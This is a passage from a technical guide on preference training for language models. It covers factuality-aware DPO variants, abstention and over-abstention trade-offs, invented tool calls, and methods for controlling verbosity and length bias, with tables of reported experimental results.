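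1. Collect about 4,000 factual questions. A language model wrote these, imitating real user requests and questions from a factuality benchmark.
2. Sample ten responses to each question from the model.
3. Calculate the factual precision of each response.
4. Consider only pairs in which precision differs by more than 0.1 and length by no more than 10%.
5. Keep the pair with the largest difference in precision, or drop the question if no pair qualifies.

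Suppose evidence supports 9 of 10 claims in a 150-word answer, 17 of 20 in a 300-word answer, and 12 of 20 in a 290-word answer. The first and third have the largest gap in precision (0.90 versus 0.60), but their lengths are too different. The second and third have similar lengths and a gap of 0.25, so the second becomes the chosen response and the third the rejected one. Without the limit on length differences, chosen responses would tend to be shorter, because leaving out doubtful claims raises precision, and DPO could teach the model to write less.

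The procedure produced 3,700 pairs. Chen and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about the facts before answering, then trained it with DPO on the pairs. They compared this with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that samples groups of responses from the current model and reinforces those that score above their group's average. The results are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

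| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO improved precision almost as much as GRPO, and its answers contained slightly more supported claims than the original model's, but GPT-4o judged them worse overall. GRPO had an advantage here because its reward included a bonus for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's, while the DPO pairs were based only on precision and length. When Chen and colleagues removed the bonus, GRPO's precision was 69.7% and its win rate fell to 43.5%. The bonus therefore seems to explain about two-thirds of the difference in win rate between the two methods.

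An early experiment shows how precision can rise while answers get worse. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim was true, but few were about Wildes. A developer could guard against this by discarding preference pairs whose chosen response answers less of the question than the rejected one, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

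Their evaluation has no human check, and it uses the original version of the same claim checker that scored the training responses. Some of the gain in precision could therefore come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

### Correcting pairs that favour falsehoods

A developer may already have a large preference set in which some chosen responses are false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method that corrects such a set using one extra label per response, h, which is 0 for a factual response and 1 for a hallucinated one.

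The first step, label flipping, swaps the chosen and rejected responses when the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. For example, if an annotator preferred a fluent answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra", flipping makes "Canberra" the chosen response. Pairs in which both responses are factual, or both hallucinated, keep their original order.

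The second step changes the loss:

loss = −log σ( β · (m − λ · Δh) )

Here m is the ordinary DPO margin, and Δh is the rejected response's label minus the chosen response's label. After flipping, Δh is 1 when only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The pair's gradient weight becomes σ(β · (λ · Δh − m)), so a positive λ makes the model learn more from pairs that differ in factuality. The reward-shaping correction described earlier works the same way.

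Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a λ of 100. The table gives the gradient weight for a pair with Δh = 1, using β = 0.1 as in the earlier examples.

| λ | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin 30 | Weight at margin 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, even this large penalty only doubles the gradient, because the weight starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. The penalty has its main effect later. By the time a pair's margin reaches 30, ordinary DPO has nearly stopped learning from it, while F-DPO still updates the model at almost full strength. On these pairs, F-DPO comes close to removing the weight, which could make text degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Chaduvula and colleagues found no general decline in helpfulness, perhaps because more than half of their pairs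 had a Δh of 0 and kept the ordinary weight.

They built 45,000 pairs from an existing preference set and from false variants that a language model wrote by adding two or three errors to correct answers. They then trained seven models. The table gives the hallucination rate, which is the share of responses to held-out prompts that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
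|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than before training. For Qwen 2 7B, the hallucination rate was 0.176 with label flipping alone, 0.150 with the added margin alone, and 0.082 with both. For Gemma 2 9B, flipping alone did as well as both together.

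These rates depend heavily on GPT-4o mini, which both labelled the training responses and judged the results. If it wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, training can teach the model to make such claims, and the test won't detect them. Its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample (correlation 0.8), but they also reflect things other than factuality. In one example, it gave a response 1 out of 10 for going along with a request to break a government agency's encryption, and gave the other model's refusal 9. The labelling prompt also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, so training partly rewarded thoroughness.

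TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has fixed answer options and needs no judge. Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on its single-answer questions rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO, so the improvement isn't only a product of the judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, the models already hallucinated rarely, and F-DPO changed their rates by no more than two percentage points in either direction. Qwen 3 8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 responses to 24, a difference small enough to be chance.

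### Facts the model doesn't have

Training a model to prefer a correct answer it never produces is an unreliable way to teach it that answer. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested this on base models in *PretrainRL*. For each fact, the chosen response was the true answer, and the rejected responses were the false answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. They compared DPO on these pairs with ordinary next-token training on the same facts, using two sets of questions that include many obscure facts. The results for Qwen 3 4B are below.

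| Training | Accuracy on PopQA | Accuracy on Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.05% | 20.65% |
| DPO | 9.67% | 33.84% |
| Next-token training | 29.97% | 37.42% |
| DPO and next-token training together | 37.69% | 46.20% |

DPO alone lowered accuracy on PopQA but raised it on the Wikidata facts, and two 8-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that when the true answer is very improbable, DPO tends to lower the false answer's probability instead of raising the true one's. Either change increases the margin between them. On PopQA, the model moved away from its old wrong answers, but the share of questions for which any of its most probable answers was right fell from 31.6% to 18.1%.

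Next-token training helped because it directly raises the probability of the true answer. Liu and colleagues recommend adding facts this way before post-training, when a model's knowledge is easier to change.

Models should be taught to say "I don't know" when they lack a fact, because a user who asks about a dose is better off with that answer than with an invented number. Liu and colleagues object that this training only conceals the problem, and they are right that the model still lacks the fact.

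### Building abstention pairs

The three invented examples below come from questions about the Vienna State Opera that a model answered correctly in nine, four and zero of ten samples.

| Question | Right in ten | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the opera house in? | 9 | It is in Vienna. | I don't know which city it is in. |
| In what year did it open? | 4 | It opened in 1869. | It opened in 1875. |
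| What did a standing ticket cost on the opening night? | 0 | I don't know what a standing ticket cost that night. | A standing ticket cost two gulden. |

In a balancing pair, the model knows the answer to the question, so the answer is the chosen response and "I don't know" is the rejected one. Without such pairs, abstentions would appear only as chosen responses, and the model could lower the loss by abstaining on everything. With equal numbers of abstention pairs and balancing pairs, "I don't know" is chosen half the time, so the model has to use the question to decide whether to abstain. The topics should match as well. If all the unknown questions are about medicine and all the known ones are about geography, the model may learn to abstain on medicine.

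An abstention can be partial. Kalai and colleagues contrast a guess of "September 30" with the less specific "sometime in autumn". If the model's samples agree on the season but not on the date, a chosen response can state the season and express uncertainty about the date.

The question with four right answers could also provide abstention pairs, but these need care. Suppose the developer prefers each of the four right answers to an abstention, and an abstention to each of the six wrong answers. Four pairs then push the abstention's probability down and six push it up, so the model learns to abstain. Giving the pairs with wrong answers an extra weight w shifts the balance. At the first step of DPO, when all margins are zero, the net push on the abstention is proportional to

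(1 − p) · w − p

where p is the share of right answers. This is positive when p is below w/(1 + w). If w equals Kalai and colleagues' penalty, t/(1 − t), the balance point is exactly t. The developer can in principle build a confidence threshold into the pairs this way, though the calculation holds only at the start of training.

Ten samples put many of these questions in the wrong group. A question the model gets right 40% of the time will produce six or more right answers in 17% of cases, and would then look like one the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5. Using mixed questions only to pair right answers with wrong ones avoids this problem.

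### The uncertain middle and over-abstention

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leaving uncertain questions out of SFT data helps. The models were trained to answer known questions and say "I don't know" to unknown ones. The standard method, R-Tuning, sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly. A stricter version samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong.

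The GeoDe method trains a probe to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, rather than relying on repeated sampling. The probe is trained on the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It draws a boundary between questions the model is likely to get right and those it is likely to get wrong. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from this boundary. Near the boundary, the probe's predictions were little better than chance.

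An and colleagues scored each model by combining how well it answered questions it had known with how well it abstained on those it hadn't. The scores below are for Qwen 3 8B, out of 100.

| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All, sorted by correctness (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only those with ten of ten right or wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Nearest the probe's boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
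| Farthest from the boundary (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Leaving out uncertain questions helped both times, by one to three points. The probe did slightly better than repeated sampling, but sampling needs no access to the model's activations and is simpler to set up.

The proportion of known questions mattered more. When An and colleagues varied it in a training set of 20,000, accuracy and the hallucination rate both rose and fell with it. They fell at lower proportions because the model abstained on questions it could have answered, which is called over-abstention. An and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning of this kind can't eliminate both hallucination and over-abstention. The proportion therefore roughly controls how often the model answers, and developers can set it according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

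### Reinforcement learning for abstention

The labels behind abstention pairs go out of date as the model learns. A model that gave no right answers to a question before training may get five in ten right after training on the accuracy pairs. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the current model's responses throughout training. TruthRL, a widely used method, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

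In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) focused on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as finding x² + y when the problem doesn't define y. On these questions, the model received 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it gained a point for a right answer and lost a point for abstaining. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and varied the penalty for wrongly abstaining.

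| Training | Right answers (answerable) | "I don't know" (answerable) | "I don't know" (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Both stages, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Both stages, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Both stages, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

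Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it should have answered. The penalty, which serves the same purpose as balancing pairs, cut this rate to 20.4%. Liang and colleagues stress that the final model still answers more questions correctly than the original one, but the last row is a fairer comparison for judging how many correct answers are lost to abstention. The same model trained only on answerable questions got 67.5% of them right, about ten points more than the model that had learned to abstain. Roughly half of the extra abstentions seem to have replaced an answer that would have been right.

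Other results are mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models, and that changing the reward directly controls this trade-off. But in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstention and found that its answer rate hardly changed. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen 3 14B with four variants of reinforcement learning and saw no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions.

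A model can also be trained to state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward a model for being right and subtract a Brier score, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by reporting its real chance of being right, and an application can use the stated confidence to decide which answers to show.

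### Missing documents and missing tools

Abstention pairs for supplied documents are built the same way. When the document lacks the answer, the chosen response says so and the rejected one gives an answer anyway. When the document contains the answer, the chosen response gives it and the rejected one wrongly claims it isn't there.

An and colleagues' results suggest that over-abstention is a serious risk here too. They took models that had learned to abstain on trivia questions and tested them with documents containing the correct answers. The original model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. With one version of GeoDe, the model learned to withhold many of its reading errors, and wrong answers fell to 9.2%, but right answers also fell, to 55.8%.

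When a request calls for a tool, a model can invent both the tool and the tool's output. *The Reasoning Trap* tested this on a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained with reinforcement learning to reason and call tools. Each request, such as one for the current time in a particular village, required one of 296 tools. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant tool in the other. The last column gives the model's reward on a separate set of tool-use tasks.

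| Model | Invented tool use, no tools | Invented tool use, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the model's reward but also made it invent tools almost every time. Training it to call tools without reasoning first raised the rates much less, to 41.4% and 63.6%, so learning to reason before acting appears to be the main cause. Training on maths problems that involved no tools also increased invented tool use.

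The DPO pairs covered both missing and available tools. They reduced the fault far more than the instruction did, but the model still invented tools more often than before reinforcement learning. It also lost nearly half of the reward it had gained, so the pairs with available tools did not fully protect its ability to use tools. Since the fault came from a known training stage, adding requests with missing tools to that stage may work better than repairing the model afterwards, though the study did not try this.

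### Caution or knowledge of one's limits

Abstention training might teach a model only to sound cautious, without making it better at recognising which questions it will get wrong. Its hallucination rate would still fall, because a model that answers fewer questions makes fewer mistakes. To test for this, a developer has to compare the hallucination rates of models that answer the same share of questions.

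Take a model that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and suppose that training makes it abstain on 30.

| What training changed | Withheld answers that would have been wrong | Wrong answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its caution | 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 40% |
| It withholds answers selectively | 24 of 30 | 16 of 70 | 23% |
| It withholds selectively and corrects four more answers | 24 of 30 | 12 of 70 | 17% |

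Zhang and colleagues write the error rate among answered questions as

r = r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original error rate and c is the share of questions answered. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the last row of the table, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.7, A is 4/70 and D is 0.8, which gives 0.17. If training had only made the model more cautious, D would be no higher than r₀.

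They measured these quantities for TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. For comparison, they took each model before TruthRL training and withheld its least confident answers until it answered the same share of questions as the trained version. One measure of confidence was the probability of the answer's tokens. Another was semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely they are spread over the groups.

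| Method | Withheld answers that would have been wrong (D) |
|---|---|
| Original model, filtered by token probability | 59.47% |
| Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

TruthRL chose when to abstain much better than the simpler filter did, so its training had taught more than a cautious tone. But the original model's samples already contained enough information to choose equally well. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the semantic entropy filter came from better answers, with an average A of 5.07%. Abstention training therefore seems to teach a model to act on existing signs of uncertainty, without improving its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. None of these methods used preference pairs, so the evidence for abstention pairs is indirect.

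This ability may not transfer well to new kinds of question. Luo and colleagues cite earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across domains, and that further fine-tuning can erode it. Terven and colleagues trained a separate model on TriviaQA to decide which of Qwen 3 14B's answers to show. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 30.9%, compared with 20.2% under a simpler confidence filter, and its error rate was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. It also did better than the simpler filter on Natural Questions, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes.

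Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions can hide a model's tendency to abstain too often. In An and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B abstained on 98.3% of questions about invented entities after R-Tuning, but a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. A useful test must also include answerable questions on the same topics.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that, instead of using abstention pairs, developers could train a model only for accuracy and leave abstention to a filter outside it. With a probe as the filter, this approach had an average error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's at the same answer rate. Its average was also 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, but the approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so that advantage is uncertain. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards.

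A filter is useful when the developer runs the model as a service, because the developer can adjust one setting to make the filter stricter for medical questions and looser for trivia. It works best for short answers, since withholding a whole page over one doubtful claim also loses the rest of the page. Abstention pairs are still useful when other people will run the model without the filter, or when the model has to express doubt about one point within a longer answer.

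## Verbosity and heavy formatting

A response is verbose when it contains text or formatting that adds nothing the user needs. The right length depends on the request. A 600-word guide to changing a bicycle tyre may be the right length, while 80 words may be too many for a question about the boiling point of water. A verbose answer can still be correct, so an evaluation that grades only correctness will miss verbosity.

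The table separates four kinds, using invented responses to the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

| Fault | Example | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "Great question! People all over the world enjoy rice." | Does the sentence help to answer the question? |
| Repetition | "So, to sum up, you can freeze cooked rice." | Is the point already in the response? |
| Needless caveat | "Every freezer is different, so results may vary." | Could the warning change what this user does? |
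| Needless list | A heading and three bullet points for one sentence of advice | Would the same words be as clear in a sentence? |

These faults need separate codes because correcting one can make other parts of a response worse. For example, a model that learned to drop all caveats would also drop useful ones, such as a warning to cool the rice quickly because bacteria in warm rice can cause food poisoning.

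### Measuring verbosity

The simplest measure compares the lengths of equally correct responses. If two models answer the same 65 of 100 questions correctly, the developer compares their word counts on those 65. Maths problems suit this measure because a writer can greatly lengthen a correct solution without making it wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a model to lengthen correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477.

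A deletion test estimates how much of a response is unnecessary, which comparing the lengths of models' responses can't show. The developer removes one sentence at a time, grades the shortened response, and restores the sentence if the grade falls. If 45 words of a 120-word response can go, 37.5% of it was unnecessary. Earlier cuts have to stay in place while later sentences are tested, because when two sentences make the same point, only one of them can go. The grader also needs a list of what the question requires, including any necessary warnings. Grading only the final number would allow the whole explanation to be cut, while an LLM judge biased towards length may lower the grade for harmless cuts.

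For open-ended requests, developers often report a win rate against a baseline model, which can depend heavily on response length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, judged by GPT-4, in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if both responses were equally long. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists both rates for models of that year.

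| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.1% | 40.5% | 1,388 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct after DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% | 1,837 |

The small Llama model is almost nine points ahead of Claude 3 Opus by the raw rate, but the two are level when length is controlled. The adjustment can also remove credit for useful length, so a developer should report both rates along with the average length.

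### How preference pairs teach length

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 pairs to teach accuracy, and the chosen response is longer in 700 of them and shorter in 300. The rule "pick the longer" then identifies the chosen response 70% of the time, whatever the responses contain. A model can use the same rule to lower its loss. The best it can do with this rule alone is to make β · m equal to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, when the chosen response is longer and −0.85 when it is shorter. The average loss is then

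0.7 · 0.357 + 0.3 · 1.204 = 0.611

compared with 0.693 at the start. With β at 0.1, a value of 0.85 means a margin of about 8.5, so training multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. With β at 0.5, the factor is only 5.4. Training normally stops well before this limit, and the model learns other things from the pairs as well. But the calculation shows how a moderate imbalance in the labels can become a strong preference in the model, especially when β is low.

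Park and colleagues saw this when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversation data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and longest at the lowest β. As in the experiment with section headings, the model learned the direction of the difference and exaggerated it far beyond the examples.

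Synthetic pairs often have much larger length gaps. In one of the sets that Curci and colleagues examined, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by a median of 524 characters. The two Qwen models that wrote that set also wrote nearly half of Dolci's pairs.

The effect can also build up if a developer repeatedly samples new responses, labels them and trains on the result. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) did this for four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose responses averaged 901 characters after SFT. The average grew to 1,709 characters when a separate reward model labelled the pairs, and to 2,412 when the model's own DPO rewards supplied the labels. The second increase was probably larger because a model that already favours long responses will keep choosing them.

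### Pairs that teach concision

The most direct remedy is a preference pair in which a concise response is chosen over a padded one with the same content. The developer can use a padded response from the model as the rejected response and the text that remains after the deletion test as the chosen one. The editor only removes text and repairs the transitions, so the chosen response keeps the model's own wording. For needless lists, the editor changes only the layout.

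| Purpose | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove padding | Can I freeze cooked rice? | Yes, if you cool it quickly and freeze it the same day. | Great question! People all over the world enjoy rice. Yes, if you cool it quickly and freeze it the same day. I hope that helps! |
| Keep necessary detail | How do I freeze cooked rice safely? | Spread it on a tray so that it cools within an hour, then freeze it in small portions the same day. Reheat it only once, until it is steaming hot. | Cool it and put it in the freezer. |

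If a set contains only pairs of the first kind, "pick the shorter" predicts every label, and the model may learn to leave out information users need. The second pair is a balancing pair: the fuller answer is preferred because the question requires it. As with abstention pairs, the two kinds should be equally common and cover the same topics, and each should include some short and some long responses. Lists need balancing pairs too, since numbered steps are often clearer than a paragraph for a recipe or an installation guide.

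Pairs built for any other purpose should match in length. In the set of 1,000 accuracy pairs, dropping 400 of the 700 pairs with a longer chosen response would leave 300 in each direction but discard 40% of the data. Sampling several responses to each prompt and picking two of similar length, as Chen and colleagues did for factuality, is usually cheaper. Limiting the length gap isn't enough by itself, because the chosen response could still be slightly longer in most of the remaining pairs. The conversations in Park and colleagues' data had an average gap of only four tokens. The developer should therefore count how often the chosen response is longer after filtering as well as before.

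When a reward model labels the preference pairs, reducing its length bias can help. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a reward model whose scores depended less on features such as length. DPO on that model's labels had a higher win rate and controlled length better than ordinary DPO, and it also did better than DPO with a length penalty.

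### Olmo 3's length control

In December 2025, Ettinger and colleagues reported how filtering preference pairs by length affected Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer in about a fifth of the pairs with a GPT judge, and at least 564 tokens longer in about a fifth of the pairs from a large and a small model. The first gap arose because LLM judges tend to choose longer responses, and the second because larger models tend to write them.

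The developers limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. They targeted those parts because extra length is often useful for reasoning tasks but annoying in ordinary conversation. To choose the limit, they trained on datasets with several cutoffs and kept the best checkpoint for each. They then chose among these checkpoints by comparing benchmark scores with response length and by trying the models themselves.

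Length control made the model's responses much shorter. It also lowered the model's scores after DPO on benchmarks where longer answers help, particularly the maths tests AIME and MATH. In the developers' informal tests, however, people almost always preferred the model with shorter responses, and the team accepted the lower scores.

The order reversed after reinforcement learning, so a developer who chose a checkpoint only by its scores after DPO would have picked the worse starting point. Training from the length-controlled checkpoint produced the better model, and its scores rose more steadily on most benchmarks. Runs that started from a higher-scoring checkpoint without length control tended to become unstable or get worse earlier.

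Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the 7-billion-parameter model benefited because reinforcement learning limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, and a model that needs fewer tokens for each step can fit more useful work into that limit. Another of their results casts some doubt on this explanation, since training with a limit of 16,000 tokens hardly changed the scores. But if the models in that comparison already wrote concisely, a larger limit would not have helped them much.

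### Penalising length in the loss

Filtering discards data, and rewriting a large preference set is expensive. Park and colleagues instead proposed R-DPO, which changes the loss. They start from the RLHF problem and subtract α points of reward for every token in a response. The derivation then follows the same steps as for DPO and gives

loss = −log σ( β · m + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. This is the reward-shaping loss described earlier, with length as the trait, so the model learns less from pairs whose chosen response is longer. The table gives the gradient weight at the start of training, when the margin is zero.

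| Chosen response | α = 0 (DPO) | α = 0.005 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens longer | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 100 tokens longer | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 100 tokens shorter | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 500 tokens shorter | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept responses much closer in length to the SFT model's. At the same β, it had no significant effect on win rates as judged by GPT-4. The clearer benefit was that they could lower β without getting longer responses. Compared with ordinary DPO runs whose responses had the same average length, the win rate improved by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

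α must be chosen carefully because a penalty that is too weak for one dataset can be far too strong for another. In Kim and colleagues' repeated rounds of training, the best R-DPO setting (α = 0.01) shortened responses only from 1,709 characters to 1,613, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's scores gave 1,689. Their own method assigns each prompt a set of desired qualities, such as conciseness or a vivid style, and includes them in the system prompt when sampling responses. The qualities are assigned in the same proportions as in the original human preferences. With this method, responses averaged 1,187 characters and the length-controlled win rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.1% for both R-DPO and training without a correction.

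### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, has no explicit penalty. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and doesn't use a reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − β · log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻| − γ )

The constant γ is a target for how far ahead the chosen response should be. The average matters when responses differ in length. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses in the earlier pair, with log-probabilities of −120 and −100, are 150 and 100 tokens long. The chosen response is 20 behind on the total, mostly because it has more tokens, but ahead on the average, at −0.8 against −1.0. Training on totals without a reference model would have to make long responses artificially probable to put this one ahead.

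DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so a long response doesn't begin training with a lower score than a short one. But changes during training still add up across tokens. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.04 adds 6 to the total for a 150-token response and only 4 for a 100-token one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's training is sensitive to length and modifies how DPO calculates a response's likelihood, which made outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

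On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7B base model had a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% after DPO, 17.4% after R-DPO and 21.5% after SimPO. When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by length, the model wrote longer and worse responses. But SimPO is better seen as a way to avoid adding length than as a way to shorten responses from a model that already writes too much. Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses averaged 1,825 characters after SimPO and 1,837 after DPO, so SimPO's higher length-controlled win rate (44.7% against 40.3%) didn't come from writing less.

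Averaging over tokens also does not correct for other unintended differences. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised form of DPO throughout, and their single-pair data still gave poor results.

### Estimating the bias from the votes

R-DPO makes the developer choose the size of the correction in advance. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, published in September 2026, describe a loss that learns it during training:

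loss = −log σ( β · m + θ · Δδ )

Here Δδ is 1 if only the chosen response has an attribute the developer has named, −1 if only the rejected response has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. θ is the annotators' estimated bias, and it starts at zero. All annotators can share one θ, or each can have a separate deviation from a shared average.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on 30,847 votes by 227 annotators and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in its pair. In pairs with one long response, the long one won 73% of the votes. The gap in the table measures how much each trained model relies on length. It is the model's accuracy at predicting held-out votes when one response is long, minus its accuracy when the lengths are similar.

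| Training | Tokens (Qwen 2.5 0.5B) | Gap | Tokens (Llama 3.1 8B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added and most of the gap. R-DPO removed more of the length, but its gap became negative because the model tended to favour the shorter response, even when annotators had preferred the longer one. With α at the published value of 0.02, the small model's responses shrank to 138 tokens. It agreed with only 29% of the votes on pairs with one long response, and a reward model scored its responses below those of the SFT model. The share of responses with Markdown formatting also rose to 70%, from 62% after DPO, so part of the pressure towards length seems to have moved to formatting.

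The over-correction may occur because R-DPO's correction grows in proportion to the difference in length, whereas the annotators' preference for longer responses hardly grew with it. In their votes, the log-odds that the longer response would win were 0.91 when it was at least 1.25 times as long as the other, and 1.05 when it was at least three times as long. At α = 0.02, a difference of 100 tokens already produces a correction of 2, about twice those log-odds. Ferrara and colleagues did not test this explanation.

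Their results also show that models learn little from some preference data apart from length. In a related set of runs, the small model trained with DPO predicted 64% of votes when one response was long but only 52% when the lengths were similar. BA-DPO removed the bias, but both figures were then between 51% and 53%, barely better than guessing.

No loss can determine from votes alone how much of a preference for length is bias. If annotators choose longer responses 73% of the time, they may like length for its own sake, or the longer responses may be better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that both explanations can fit the votes equally well. By default, BA-DPO keeps a model close to the reference model's behaviour, so it won't make the model concise if SFT left it verbose. Annotators can provide the missing information by comparing a concise response with a padded version that has the same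 content, because any vote for the padded version must reflect a liking for length.

The results for formatting were less clear. Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO raised the frequency of Markdown in the small model's responses only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. BA-DPO reduced the formatting gap from 0.066 to 0.004. When DPO does amplify a formatting habit, as it did with Dolci, reward shaping and token removal can largely reverse it. These corrections apply only to the attributes the developer names, so length and formatting both need checking afterwards.

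### Reward models that penalise length

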